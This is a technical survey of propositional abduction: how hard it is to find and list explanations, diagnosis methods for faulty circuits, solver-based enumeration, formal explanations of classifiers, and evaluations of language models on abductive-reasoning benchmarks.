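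### Finding one explanation and finding the best

Finding one minimal explanation is easy when the assumptions never contradict each other or cancel each other's effects, and the rules are simple enough for a quick entailment test. The reasoner first makes all the assumptions. If they don't explain the observation, no explanation exists. Otherwise, the reasoner checks the assumptions one by one and drops each one if the remaining assumptions still explain the observation without it. Zanuttini (2003), in *New Polynomial Classes for Logic-Based Abduction*, credits this procedure to Bart Selman and Hector Levesque, and notes that checking the assumptions in a different order can produce a different minimal explanation.

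The order in which the reasoner drops hypotheses greatly affects the quality of the explanation. Suppose that one virus could account for all nine of a patient's symptoms, and that each symptom also has a separate possible cause. If the reasoner drops the virus first, it is left with nine separate causes. This set is minimal because each cause is now needed, but it is a worse explanation than the virus alone.

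Schmidt and colleagues describe the best explanation as the most plausible combination of hypotheses that explains all the data. In 1991 Tom Bylander and colleagues showed that finding a best explanation is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, even for independent hypotheses, where finding any explanation takes only polynomial time. For example, if all the causes are equally rare, the most plausible explanation is the one with the fewest causes, and finding the smallest set of causes that covers a list of symptoms is a classic NP-hard problem. When hypotheses can exclude or cancel one another, finding any explanation at all becomes hard.

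### Measuring the time it takes to make a list

No method can list 184,756 explanations in less time than it takes to write them down. Since the list can be exponentially long, every method would look slow if its running time were judged only against the size of the problem. One alternative is to measure the total time against the combined size of the problem and the list. A person who may stop early will care more about the wait for the next explanation.

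Creignou, Kröll and colleagues (2016), in *A Complexity Theory for Hard Enumeration Problems*, use two limits on the wait for each output. A method has *polynomial delay* if three waits are all polynomial in the size of the problem: the time before the first output, the time between consecutive outputs, and the time after the last output to establish that there are no more. A method runs in *incremental polynomial time* if these waits are polynomial in the size of the problem and the number of outputs so far.

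The difference can be large. If every pump explanation takes a millisecond to find, the whole list takes about three minutes. If the first takes one millisecond, the second two, the third three and so on, the last one alone takes three minutes and the whole list takes 197 days.

For anyone who needs a complete set, the wait between the last explanation and the end of the search matters as much as the waits between explanations. Even if a program has printed every explanation, the user can't tell whether the list is complete until the program establishes that none remain.

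### Building explanations one assumption at a time

A standard way to list solutions is to build them piece by piece and abandon any partial solution that cannot be completed. For abduction, the program goes through the abducibles in a fixed order and tries both including and excluding each one. Before it follows either branch, it calls an oracle to check whether the choices so far can still lead to an explanation.

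That question is another abduction problem. The program includes an abducible by adding it to the background knowledge and excludes one by deleting it from the list of abducibles. The oracle then only has to decide whether the altered problem has an explanation. Complexity theorists call this property self-reducibility, and it lets the program list every explanation using only an oracle for existence.

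In the web page example, after another site has loaded on the laptop, the search goes as follows:

1. Including "router off" leads nowhere, because it contradicts the new fact. Excluding it leaves a way forward.
2. The same is true of "provider outage".
3. Both including and excluding "wrong address record" can still lead to an explanation, so the search splits.
4. With the wrong address record included, "server down" can be in or out. This gives two explanations, the pair and the wrong address record alone.
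5. With the wrong address record excluded, "server down" has to be in, which gives the third explanation.

This takes ten calls to the oracle, two at each of the five points where the program makes a choice. The calls that return "no" show that there is no fourth explanation. The program only enters branches that lead to an explanation, so between consecutive outputs it makes at most two calls per abducible, and therefore at most 40 for the twenty pumps.

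The method therefore lists all explanations with polynomial delay, given an oracle for Σ₂ᵖ questions. Creignou and colleagues proved that listing explanations is complete for the class of listing problems solvable this way with oracle questions of polynomial size. Any method for listing explanations could thus be adapted, with a similar delay, to every other problem in the class. A weaker oracle would not be enough unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which most complexity theorists doubt.

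Their theorem is about all explanations, including those with unnecessary assumptions. Listing only the minimal ones is awkward for this search, because a partial set may extend to an explanation without extending to a minimal one. One could list explanations that assign true or false to every abducible and shrink each of them, but Zanuttini warns that several may shrink to the same minimal explanation. With twenty causes that each suffice, 1,048,575 full explanations shrink to 20 minimal ones. After finding each minimal explanation, one could instead add a constraint that rules out everything containing it. This avoids repeats, but each added constraint makes later questions to the oracle longer.

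Fault diagnosis can be easier. In one common version, an engineer describes how each component behaves when it works, observes something that contradicts the description, and looks for the smallest sets of components whose failure would remove the contradiction. Creignou and colleagues show that an NP oracle is enough to list these sets with polynomial delay. Their algorithm first finds the smallest size at which a diagnosis exists, then runs the same branching search for sets of that size. The problem is a level easier because a diagnosis only has to be consistent with the observation and doesn't have to entail it.

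### Simpler rules

Restricting the form of the background knowledge can also make abduction easier. The table shows how hard it is to decide whether a single observed fact has an explanation, and to count the minimal explanations of several facts together. #P is the class of counting problems that corresponds to NP and includes counting the assignments that satisfy a set of statements. Most of these results are in Thomas and Vollmer's survey.

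| Form of the rules | Does an explanation exist? | How many minimal ones are there? |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | #·coNP-complete, thought to be harder than #P |
| Horn: "if a and b, then c" or "a and b cannot both be true" | NP-complete | #P-complete |
| Definite Horn: only "if a and b, then c" | Polynomial time | #P-complete |
| At most two statements in each rule | Polynomial time | #P-complete |
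| Parity: an odd (or even) number of certain statements are true | Polynomial time | #P-complete |

Finding an explanation is easy with definite Horn rules because they cannot produce a contradiction, so the reasoner can assume everything and then shrink the set. This shortcut no longer works once rules such as "a and b cannot both be true" are allowed. Even with definite Horn rules, some questions about minimal explanations remain hard. The survey cites a 1990 result by Friedrich, Gottlob and Nejdl that deciding whether an assumption occurs in some explanation takes polynomial time, while deciding whether it occurs in some *minimal* explanation is NP-complete. The questions differ because an unnecessary assumption can often be added to an explanation, but not to a minimal one.

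Parity rules can describe a staircase light with a switch on each floor, where flipping any switch changes the light. They are systems of linear equations in which 1 + 1 = 0, and Zanuttini solves them by Gaussian elimination, the method students learn for ordinary equations.

*Complexity Classifications for Propositional Abduction in Post's Framework* (Creignou, Schmidt and Thomas, 2010) restricts the connectives instead. If the background formulas use only "and", only "or" or only parity, a program can list the explanations of a single fact with polynomial delay and little memory. If the formulas can mix "and" with "or", deciding whether an explanation exists is NP-complete. With full use of negation, the problem is again at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

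With "or" alone, counting explanations is hard even though listing them is easy. Suppose a greenhouse alarm sounds whenever two neighbouring heaters are both off, so that for each such pair the background knowledge contains "the first is on, or the second is on, or the alarm sounds". It is easy to find an explanation for the alarm, since any two neighbours that are off will do. It is harder to count how many of the possible on-off settings would explain it. With three heaters in a row, 3 of the 8 settings do, and in the other 5 at least one heater of every neighbouring pair is on. Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that counting those other settings is #P-complete for arbitrary layouts. With n heaters, the number of explanations is 2ⁿ minus that count, so it is just as hard to compute. A program can therefore list explanations at a steady pace without giving any idea of how many are left.

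### Beating exhaustive search

Two problems can both be complete for Σ₂ᵖ and still take very different amounts of time. For n = 40 statements, a method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about a trillion steps, while one that takes 2^(n/2) needs about a million. Lagerkvist, Maizia and Schmidt (2025) asked in *A Fine-Grained Complexity View on Propositional Abduction* when a method can be faster than trying every possibility, where n is now the number of variables in the background knowledge.

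With n abducibles, trying everything takes about 2ⁿ steps if explanations may contain negations, but the obvious method takes about 3ⁿ if they may not. Checking a set of k assumptions can mean going through 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ situations, because the other n − k abducibles are left open, and the total over all sets is 3ⁿ. Lagerkvist and colleagues cut this to 2ⁿ by starting from the full set of abducibles and working down. For each set, the program checks only the situations in which every other abducible is false. If the observation can fail in one of these, neither the set nor any of its subsets is an explanation, so the program discards them all.

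To go below 2ⁿ, they used background knowledge that leaves few situations possible. The program lists those situations and groups them by which abducibles are true. If the observation holds in every situation in a group, that group's combination of abducibles is an explanation. The method therefore finds all explanations that fix each abducible as true or false.

The method works well for rules that require exactly one of several statements to be true, such as a rule that a machine is in exactly one of its operating modes. Abduction with such rules is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, yet the method takes only about 2^(n/2) steps for n variables. Lagerkvist and colleagues believe this is the first time anyone has beaten exhaustive search on a Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem, measured by the number of variables. However, the method's memory use can also grow exponentially.

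The limits they found for other rules rest on the strong exponential-time hypothesis, an unproved assumption that no method for satisfiability in general is substantially faster than 2ⁿ. If it holds, and explanations may contain negations, then no method is substantially faster than 2ⁿ for rules that link up to four statements each. For Horn rules, the hypothesis only rules out methods substantially faster than 1.26ⁿ, a rate at which three more variables double the time, so a method much faster than 2ⁿ might still exist. The paper leaves open the cases where each rule links at most two or three statements.

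### Facets

Someone who cannot list every explanation may still be able to find out which assumptions vary between them. Schmidt and colleagues introduced facets to abduction for this purpose. A facet is an assumption that occurs in some but not all minimal explanations.

In their example, Pedro goes out for the usual Wednesday sailing race and finds nobody there. He knows that there is no race on a Wednesday if the wind is calm or if there is a storm. The abducibles are "Wednesday", "calm", "storm" and "raining". There are six explanations, of which two are minimal: "Wednesday" with "calm", and "Wednesday" with "storm". The facets are "calm" and "storm". "Wednesday" is not a facet because it is in both minimal explanations, and "raining" is not a facet because it is in neither. The definition has to refer to minimal explanations, because otherwise "raining" would count as a facet just because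 it can be added to either one without invalidating it.

Finding all the facets takes one yes-or-no question per abducible, so the pump example needs only twenty questions, although it has 184,756 minimal explanations. In general each question is at the second level, like deciding whether an explanation exists. If satisfiability is easy to decide for the given rules, the complexity of each question drops to NP or lower. For example, if every rule has the form "x implies y", Schmidt and colleagues can identify facets in polynomial time, although counting the explanations of several facts is #P-complete. With definite Horn rules, one explanation is easy to find, but deciding whether an assumption is a facet is NP-complete, because the program has to find an explanation that needs that assumption.

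Facets don't show how the assumptions combine. Twenty causes that each suffice, ten symptoms with two causes each, and the twenty pumps all have 20 facets, but they have 20, 1,024 and 184,756 minimal explanations respectively. This limits the use of facets as a test of coverage. If Pedro's list contains only the calm Wednesday, learning that "storm" is a facet would show him that he has missed an explanation. But a list of two explanations for the pressure loss, one with faults in the first ten pumps and the other with faults in the last ten, includes every facet and still omits 184,754 minimal explanations.

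## Listing every explanation with a solver

Despite the worst-case results, programs list every explanation for many practical problems. They need a finite vocabulary and rules in a formal language, so that a solver can answer each question that arises during the search. The basic method comes from fault diagnosis. Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, and de Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, developed it independently.

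### Conflicts in a faulty circuit

Both papers use the same small circuit, in which three multipliers (M1, M2 and M3) feed two adders (A1 and A2). The five inputs are 3, 2, 2, 3 and 3. M1 multiplies the first and third inputs, M2 the second and fourth, and M3 the third and fifth, so each should produce 6. A1 adds the results of M1 and M2, and A2 adds those of M2 and M3, so both should output 12. A2 does output 12, but A1 outputs 10.

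A conflict is a set of components that cannot all be working, given the readings. For example, if M1, M2 and A1 all work, the first output is 6 + 6 = 12. The reading is 10, so at least one of the three is broken, and {A1, M1, M2} is a conflict.

The other conflict is easier to miss because it involves the output that looks right. If A1 and M1 work, M1 supplied 6 of the first output's 10, so M2 must have supplied 4, whether or not M2 works. If M3 and A2 also work, M3 supplied 6 and the second output should be 4 + 6 = 10. It reads 12, so {A1, A2, M1, M3} is also a conflict.

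Adding a component to a conflict always gives another conflict, so the program only needs the minimal ones. This circuit has no others.

### From conflicts to diagnoses

Every conflict contains at least one broken component, so a diagnosis must include at least one member of every conflict. A set that does this is called a hitting set. Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts. If a set of suspects hits every conflict, the remaining components contain no conflict, so we can consistently assume that they all work.

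De Kleer and Williams build the diagnoses by taking the conflicts one at a time:

1. At the start, the only minimal candidate is the empty set, meaning that nothing is broken.
2. The conflict {A1, M1, M2} rules this out. The program replaces it with {A1}, {M1} and {M2}.
3. The conflict {A1, A2, M1, M3} contains A1 and M1, so {A1} and {M1} stay. It does not contain M2, so the program extends {M2} with each member of the conflict in turn. This gives {M2, A1}, {M2, M1}, {M2, A2} and {M2, M3}.
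4. The program deletes {M2, A1} and {M2, M1}, because they contain {A1} and {M1}.

Four minimal diagnoses remain: {A1}, {M1}, {M2, A2} and {M2, M3}. Any set of broken components that contains one of them also fits the readings, so together they represent 27 of the 32 possible sets. An engineer who is sure that only one component is broken can take the components in both conflicts, A1 and M1.

Reiter's version looks for conflicts only as needed, by growing a tree. At the root, the program assumes that everything works and calls a solver, which returns a conflict, say {A1, M1, M2}. The program makes a branch for each member, treats that component as broken, and checks whether the rest still contain a conflict. On the branches for A1 and M1 they do not, so {A1} and {M1} are diagnoses. On the branch for M2, the solver returns {A1, A2, M1, M3}, which creates four more branches. Two of these contain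 a known diagnosis, so the program closes them without calling the solver. The solver finds no conflict on the other two, so {M2, A2} and {M2, M3} are also diagnoses. The tree takes six calls, compared with 32 for testing every subset.

### Restoring consistency

These diagnoses do not have to entail the readings. "A1 is broken" does not imply that the first output is 10, because a broken adder could output anything. Reiter only requires the assumption that the suspects are broken and everything else works to be consistent with the circuit's description and the readings. Creignou and colleagues found this version of the problem to be a level easier than abduction by entailment. It also saves the engineer a lot of work, because they only have to describe how each component behaves when it works.

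The disadvantage is that the method accepts faults that may be physically impossible. {M2, M3} fits the readings only if M2 outputs 4 and M3 outputs 8, so that their errors cancel in the second sum. Under the entailment definition, this would not be an explanation unless some rule produced those values. If the only rule about faults is that a worn multiplier outputs 2 less than it should, the only explanation is that M1 is worn and everything else works, which entails both readings. A worn M2 would have lowered the second output too.

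An engineer can also add descriptions of faults to the consistency method, but then adding components to a minimal diagnosis no longer always gives another diagnosis. Suppose a broken multiplier always outputs 0, while a broken adder can output anything. If A1 worked, the first output could only be 12, 6 or 0, so A1 must be broken, and {A1} is the only minimal diagnosis. But {A1, M2} is not a diagnosis, because M2 would output 0 and a working A2 would then output 6. A user who needs every diagnosis must therefore list more than the minimal ones.

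### Find one, block it, repeat

An ordinary satisfiability solver returns one solution at a time, but running it in a loop can list them all. The program encodes the circuit's components, wiring and readings, with one true-or-false variable per component for "broken". Each time the solver finds a solution, the program records which components are broken, adds a constraint that forbids that answer, and runs the solver again. The list is complete when no solution is left.

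The number of rounds depends on what the constraint forbids. If it forbids only the exact set just found, the circuit takes 27 rounds before the final one. If the program first shrinks each set to a minimal diagnosis and then forbids every set that contains it, four rounds are enough, although the shrinking takes extra solver calls.

The constraint should also mention only the abducibles, because a solution fixes the values on the internal wires as well, and these can vary while the diagnosis stays the same. If all five components are broken and each of the three internal wires can carry 16 values, that one diagnosis appears in 16³ = 4,096 solutions.

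When an explanation has to entail the observation, each round also needs a solver call to check the entailment.

### Answer set programming

In answer set programming, the user writes a problem as logical rules, and a solver returns its solutions, the "answer sets". The dead web page takes six lines:

```
{router_off; outage; wrong_address; server_down}.
fails :- router_off.
fails :- outage.
fails :- wrong_address.
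fails :- server_down.
:- not fails.
```

The first line lets the solver assume any combination of the four causes. The symbol ":-" means "if", so the next four lines say that the page fails if any one of the causes is present. The last line has nothing before the symbol, which makes it a constraint that rejects any answer in which the page does not fail. The solver returns 15 answer sets, one for each explanation. If another site loads on the laptop, the user can rule out two causes by adding ":- router_off." and ":- outage.", which leaves 3 answer sets.

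The language is non-monotonic, because "not fails" in the last line holds only as long as no rule supports "fails". Takemura, Otani and Inoue chose it for *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026) partly because one call to the solver can list every solution, and because an extra line can make the solver prefer answers with fewer assumptions. The main drawback they report is memory use, because the system writes out every rule for every combination of objects it could apply to before the search begins, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially.

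### Listing conflicts and repairs together

Each minimal diagnosis of the circuit is also a minimal repair, which is a minimal set of components that an engineer could stop trusting to remove the contradiction. *Computing Minimal Sets on Propositional Formulae I* (2014) defines minimal conflicts and minimal repairs for any contradictory set of constraints and notes the hitting-set duality between them, in which the repairs are the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts and vice versa. A set that hits all four of the circuit's repairs must contain A1, M1, and either M2 or both A2 and M3, so the minimal hitting sets are the two conflicts.

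An algorithm called CAMUS uses this duality in two stages, first listing all the repairs and then computing the conflicts from them. If there are too many repairs to list, the second stage never begins. According to *Tunable Online MUS/MSS Enumeration* (2016), the wish to get at least some conflicts in such cases led to MARCO, which finds conflicts and repairs in the same loop. MARCO keeps a record of the sets it has settled and repeats these steps:

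1. Pick an unsettled set of components that cannot grow without becoming a settled one, and assume that all its members work.
2. Check with a solver whether this is consistent with the readings.
3. If it is, the components left out are a minimal repair. Mark the picked set and all its subsets as settled.
4. If it is not, drop components one by one for as long as the contradiction remains. The result is a minimal conflict. Mark it and all its supersets as settled.

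Every round produces a new conflict or a new repair, so the circuit takes six rounds, and the search ends when every set is settled. The fourth step can take much of the computing time. *Recursive Online Enumeration of All Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets* (2017) criticises MARCO for shrinking very large sets, and proposes an algorithm that looks for smaller ones to shrink. According to *Efficient MUS Enumeration of Horn Formulae with Applications to Axiom Pinpointing* (2015), the two-stage approach of CAMUS may be better when listing all the repairs is feasible.

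### The order of the list, and stopping early

Reiter's tree grows level by level, so it lists all the single faults, then the double faults, and so on. Other methods can also list by size if an optimising solver picks the smallest remaining set each time. The same kind of solver can list by probability when components fail independently and each type has a known failure rate. Because the probabilities multiply, their logarithms add, so the solver gives each component a weight and looks for the lowest total.

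The two orders can differ a lot. Suppose that 10% of multipliers are broken, but only 0.1% of adders. A list by size puts {A1} and {M1} before the two pairs. A list by prior probability puts the minimal diagnoses in the order {M1}, {M2, M3}, {A1}, {M2, A2}, and the pair of multipliers is about 12 times as probable as the single adder. De Kleer and Williams's program takes such failure rates as input and also uses them to choose the next measurement.

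The order in which a program lists explanations determines what a user knows after stopping it early. If it lists the smallest explanations first and has finished the pairs, any missing explanation has at least three members. If it lists the most probable first, no missing explanation is more probable than the last one listed. MARCO in its basic form gives neither guarantee, though everything it has listed is correct. The conflicts it finds also limit what can be missing. If it has found only the conflict {A1, M1, M2}, the user knows that every diagnosis includes at least one of those three components.

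De Kleer and Williams's step-by-step construction is riskier to interrupt, because after the first conflict its list contains {M2}, which is not a diagnosis.

### All the reasons for a classifier's prediction

Much current work applies these methods to classifiers, which are programs that assign an input to a class. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) defines an abductive explanation of a prediction as a minimal set of features whose values guarantee it, whatever values the other features have. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values could be changed to give a different class. The abducibles are statements of the form "this feature has this value", the classifier is the background knowledge, and its output is the observation. An abductive explanation entails that output, so it meets the usual logical definition.

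Ji and Darwiche (2026), in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, give the example of Susan, who is over 55, has blood type A and is overweight. A classifier predicts that she is susceptible to a disease. The prediction has two abductive explanations, her age with her blood type and her age with her weight. It also has two contrastive explanations, her age alone and her blood type with her weight. The contrastive explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the abductive ones, and vice versa. All four explain the classifier's output and don't show what would make Susan ill.

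Even a small decision tree can have many abductive explanations for one prediction. An example from *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) has seven yes-or-no features, the first six of which form three pairs. The prediction changes if the seventh feature changes or if both features in any pair change, so there are four contrastive explanations. An abductive explanation consists of the seventh feature and one feature from each pair, so there are 2³ = 8. With r pairs, there are r + 1 contrastive explanations and 2ʳ abductive ones.

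Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2026), in *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions*, use a relative of MARCO to explain why an automaton, a simple machine that reads a word letter by letter, accepts or rejects it. One of their automata accepts "bccc" and "abcd", among other words, but rejects "accc". The search for contrastive explanations goes as follows:

1. Changing no letters leaves the word rejected, so some set of letters must guarantee the rejection. The program finds one, the first and fourth letters.
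2. Any successful change must alter one of these. Changing the first letter is enough, because "bccc" is accepted.
3. Changing only the fourth letter never works, so there must be another abductive explanation. The program finds the first and second letters.
4. Any further contrastive explanation must hit both abductive ones without using the first letter, so it has to include the second and fourth. Changing these can give "abcd", which is accepted.
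5. No other set of letters meets these conditions, so both lists are complete.

In the experiments, the automata had an average of 50 abductive and 255 contrastive explanations per word. Runs that finished took an average of 19 to 24 seconds, depending on the version of the algorithm. These averages leave out the hardest instances, which reached the 600-second limit. There were about 1,000 of these in one set of problems on paths through mazes.

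Ji and Darwiche do most of the work in advance. They studied random forests, which classify an input by a majority vote of many decision trees. Their program first compiles the forest into logical formulas, one for each class, and can then list all the abductive explanations of any prediction. The results for six of their 19 datasets show how the two costs vary, with averages per formula for compiling and per prediction for listing:

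| Dataset | Features | Trees | Time to compile | Abductive explanations | Time to list them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iris | 4 | 100 | 3.9 s | 1.0 | 0.0001 s |
| ann-thyroid | 21 | 100 | 2,228 s | 3.5 | 0.03 s |
| wine-recog | 13 | 25 | 3,155 s | 40 | 1.3 s |
| twonorm | 20 | 10 | 74 s | 122 | 3.1 s |
| ring | 20 | 25 | 512 s | 132 | 7.4 s |
| ionosphere | 34 | 16 | 455 s | 761 | 77 s |

Spending most of an hour on compilation makes sense for someone who will explain thousands of predictions, but much less so for someone explaining only one. The forests with the longest lists of explanations are also small, with at most 25 trees.

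Takemura and colleagues tested larger forests, with 100 trees, on 20 datasets and allowed 100 seconds per prediction. For single decision trees, both their answer set programs and PyXAI, a tool based on satisfiability solving, always listed every abductive and contrastive explanation. For random forests, PyXAI finished listing the contrastive explanations in 42.6% of cases and answer set programming in 6.4%. They also listed "majority explanations", minimal sets of conditions that each guarantee the votes of more than half the trees. For these, answer set programming finished in 6.4% of cases and PyXAI in 0.4%. On one dataset, the predictions for which answer set programming finished had more than 133,000 majority explanations each on average. A list that long is impractical for a person to read, but a program can compute statistics from it.

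Finding one explanation is usually much easier than finding all of them. In Takemura and colleagues' tests on random forests, PyXAI found a single majority explanation in every case and answer set programming found one in 98.7% of cases. In Ignatiev and colleagues' experiments, extracting a single counterfactual explanation, a set of feature values that guarantees a different prediction, was efficient. They report that listing all the closest changes that would alter the prediction takes a lot of computation, and may be infeasible when there are infinitely many possible inputs with no compact description.

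Which type of explanation to search for first can matter as much as which solver to use. *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution* (2023) compares versions of MARCO that target abductive or contrastive explanations. On one dataset, complete runs averaged 670 seconds when targeting abductive explanations and 33,391 seconds for contrastive ones.

If a run is stopped early, though, targeting abductive explanations can give an unrepresentative list. On several datasets it found more of them, but they were too alike to give a good estimate of each feature's importance. A feature's importance is the share of all abductive explanations that contain it. For Susan, that share is 1 for age and 0.5 each for blood type and weight. Starting with contrastive explanations and switching later gave more varied results.

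### Someone has to write the rules

A solver can prove that a list is complete only for the rules and vocabulary it is given. The four diagnoses of the circuit are complete if the fault lies in the five components, but they leave out a short circuit between two wires. De Kleer and Williams suggest treating the absence of short circuits as one more assumption. Every prediction about the circuit then depends on it, so it joins both conflicts, and "there is a short circuit" becomes a fifth minimal diagnosis. The solver can list this possibility only if someone has thought to include it. Their method also assumes that each component behaves consistently, so an intermittent fault could make a complete list wrong.

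Writing the rules takes work even for simple devices. Reiter's description of an adding circuit with five logic gates covers the behaviour of each type of gate, every connection, the permitted inputs and the laws of Boolean algebra. A description of a patient or a home network would need far more, and much of it would be uncertain.

If the rules are written in the more expressive full first-order logic, which can make general statements about unlimited numbers of objects, no program can decide consistency in every case. *ABD* (Batzoglou, 2026), a benchmark that tests language models on abduction, avoids this by limiting each problem to small worlds of 9 to 12 objects, with two properties and two relations, so that a solver can check every answer exactly.

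Classifiers are a convenient application because training has already produced the rules and the features supply the vocabulary. But a classifier contains no information about which inputs can occur. An abductive explanation must guarantee the prediction for every combination of values, including a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience, so it may need more features than it would if impossible combinations were excluded. Ignatiev and colleagues cite several methods that add constraints to exclude such cases, but a person or data must supply these constraints.

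## Generating explanations with a language model

A language model removes most of the work of writing rules. It learns background knowledge and vocabulary from a large amount of text, so nobody has to put them into a formal language. A user can describe the dead web page in a sentence and ask what might be wrong. The answer may well include the browser extension, which a solver could not list until someone added it to the abducibles.

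But the user loses both of the solver's guarantees. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually by sampling from a probability distribution over possible continuations. This procedure doesn't check whether a proposed explanation is consistent with what the user knows, or whether it would account for the observation. It also has no equivalent of the solver's last call, which proves that the list is complete, so if a model stops after five explanations, the user can't tell whether there are more. It is even unclear what "complete" means when explanations can use any words in the language.

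### Early experiments

*Abductive Commonsense Reasoning* (Bhagavatula, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced ART, a dataset of about 20,000 story fragments. Each fragment gives the beginning and end of a short story, and an explanation has to describe what happened in between. For example, Jenny leaves a window slightly open when she goes to work and comes home to a mess, which a burglary would explain.

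ART has two tasks. In the selection task, a model picks the more plausible of two hypotheses. Bhagavatula and colleagues offered only two because any situation has a massive number of possible hypotheses. Their best model chose correctly 68.9% of the time, compared with 91.4% for people and 50% for guessing. In the generation task, a model writes the hypothesis itself. Crowdworkers judged that 44.6% of the best model's hypotheses explained the story, compared with 96.0% of those written by people. Although nearly all the human-written hypotheses were good explanations, they scored only 8 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures word overlap with reference answers.

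In *ProofWriter*, Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020) give a model facts and rules in simple English and a statement that does not follow from them. The model must list every fact that would make the statement provable if it alone were added. Suppose that Erin is young, that anyone young and not kind is big, and that anyone big and young is quiet. "Erin is quiet" does not follow, but it would if we added "Erin is big" or "Erin is not kind". To get the full list for each problem, Tafjord and colleagues generated every possible fact in a formal version of the problem and tested each with a theorem prover.

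Their model, fine-tuned (trained further) on such problems, gave exactly the right list for 94.5% of the 7,067 test problems. It missed more facts when the proofs were longer, finding 98% of those that completed a one-step proof, 76% for four steps, and 7 of 19 for five. On one set of hand-written rules about electricity, the share of exactly correct lists fell to 62%. So a network can learn to list explanations when its training data contain complete lists, but a theorem prover had to produce those lists, and nobody has them for everyday problems.

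In *Natural Language Deduction with Incomplete Information*, Sprague, Bostrom and colleagues (2022) removed one premise from each of a set of plain-English proofs and built a system to recover it without a fixed vocabulary. One model receives a conclusion and a premise and proposes up to 40 candidates for the missing premise. Given the premise "a reptile does not have fur" and the conclusion that birds and reptiles do not have fur, it might propose "birds do not have fur". A second model then derives a conclusion from the candidate and the known premise, and the system keeps the candidate only if the derived conclusion is close enough to the original.

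This check made the reasoning much sounder, but it also removed many good candidates. In the top-ranked proofs, the share of steps that human annotators judged valid rose from 52.8% to 87.0%. On elementary science proofs, however, the share of missing premises that the system appeared to recover fell from 39% to 14%. Some of the lost recoveries were false, since annotators confirmed only 68% of apparent recoveries without the check and 82% with it. After adjusting for those rates, the share still fell from roughly 27% to roughly 11%. Sprague and colleagues call this measure coverage, but it records whether the system found one particular premise, not what share of all suitable premises it found.

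They also trained a model to produce the missing premise directly, without a proof. It recovered 56% of the missing premises, and still recovered 32% when they hid the conclusion. Without the conclusion, there is no way to work out what is missing, so the model must often have been guessing from regularities in the dataset.

### Choosing an explanation and producing one

In their survey, Salimi and colleagues sort methods for abduction with language models into prompting, fine-tuning, retrieval, teams of agents, and hybrids with symbolic programs. Prompting is the simplest, since the user describes the observations and asks for an explanation.

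In *AbductionBench*, Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models this way on 50 problems from each of 27 existing datasets. The datasets come from ten domains, including medicine, cybersecurity and formal logic. In 21 of them the evidence is static, meaning the model gets all of it at once. In one it is passive, arriving in a fixed order over several turns. In the other five it is interactive, so the model's questions or actions determine what it sees next. The researchers ran every static problem three times with a prompt for a direct answer and three times with a prompt for written reasoning first.

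Models did far better at choosing an explanation than at writing one. On ART, the average score was 84.5 for choosing between two explanations and 38.2 for writing one. On e-CARE, a dataset about everyday causes and effects, the averages were 82.8 and 47.5.

The two tasks are scored differently, which probably accounts for part of the gap. Random guessing between two options scores 50 on average. If we assume that the models guessed at random on every problem they couldn't solve, a score of 84.5 means they solved about 69% of the problems, and 82.8 means about 66%. For the written explanations, another language model compares each one with a single reference answer and gives 0 to any with a different cause. One ART problem begins with the narrator's wife having a public holiday off work and ends with the couple relaxing on the couch. The correct option is that they spent the day cycling at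 the lake. The explanation "we spent the day painting the house" would score 0, even though it explains the evening just as well.

The e-CARE tasks may also differ in content. In the original dataset, the generation task is to explain why a given cause has a given effect, rather than to find the cause.

The scores also can't be compared with those from 2019, when crowdworkers accepted any hypothesis that explained the story. GPT-2 scored 44.6% on ART under that standard, while much newer models averaged 38.2 under the new scoring, which doesn't show how many of the rejected explanations were good. Salimi and colleagues report that they checked samples of the judge's verdicts by hand but did not evaluate its accuracy systematically.

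Some of the gap is still likely to be real, because choosing an explanation requires less than writing one. The benchmark includes Jev, a commercial decision system that picks from a list of options and does not write explanations. It scored 86.7 on choosing in ART and 88.0 in e-CARE, about as well as the large language models. It scored much lower on long cases with many clues, such as detective stories, where it scored 36.0 and the best language model scored 73.3. A high score on choosing between short explanations is therefore poor evidence that a system can produce them.

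Models also did worse when they could select more than one option, by 10.6 points on average and by 27.7 for the smallest model. Asking a model which of several candidates are acceptable poses the same difficulty, because the model has to judge each candidate separately instead of picking the best.

### Reasoning before answering

Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering is meant to help it find explanations that take several steps. The results depend heavily on the task. The table gives scores for answering directly, then for answering after written reasoning. NeuLR and ProofWriter are logic problems. In UNcommonsense, the model explains unusual situations, and in UniADILR, it gives a hypothesis in a formal reasoning problem.

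| Model | NeuLR | ProofWriter | UNcommonsense | UniADILR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 58.7 → 64.7 | 37.3 → 40.0 | 78.7 → 78.7 | 42.7 → 33.3 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 68.7 → 66.0 | 40.0 → 44.0 | 71.3 → 70.0 | 72.0 → 76.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 54.0 → 70.7 | 42.0 → 47.3 | 66.0 → 58.0 | 64.0 → 46.7 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 52.7 → 66.7 | 34.0 → 59.3 | 74.7 → 63.4 | 14.0 → 14.3 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 30.0 → 64.0 | 39.3 → 17.3 | 73.3 → 68.7 | 40.0 → 2.7 |
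| Gemma-4-E2B | 28.0 → 62.0 | 15.3 → 52.7 | 64.0 → 55.3 | 9.3 → 4.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 13.3 → 68.0 | 16.0 → 52.0 | 48.7 → 47.3 | 13.3 → 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 3.3 → 37.3 | 7.3 → 8.7 | 34.7 → 18.7 | 0.7 → 3.3 |

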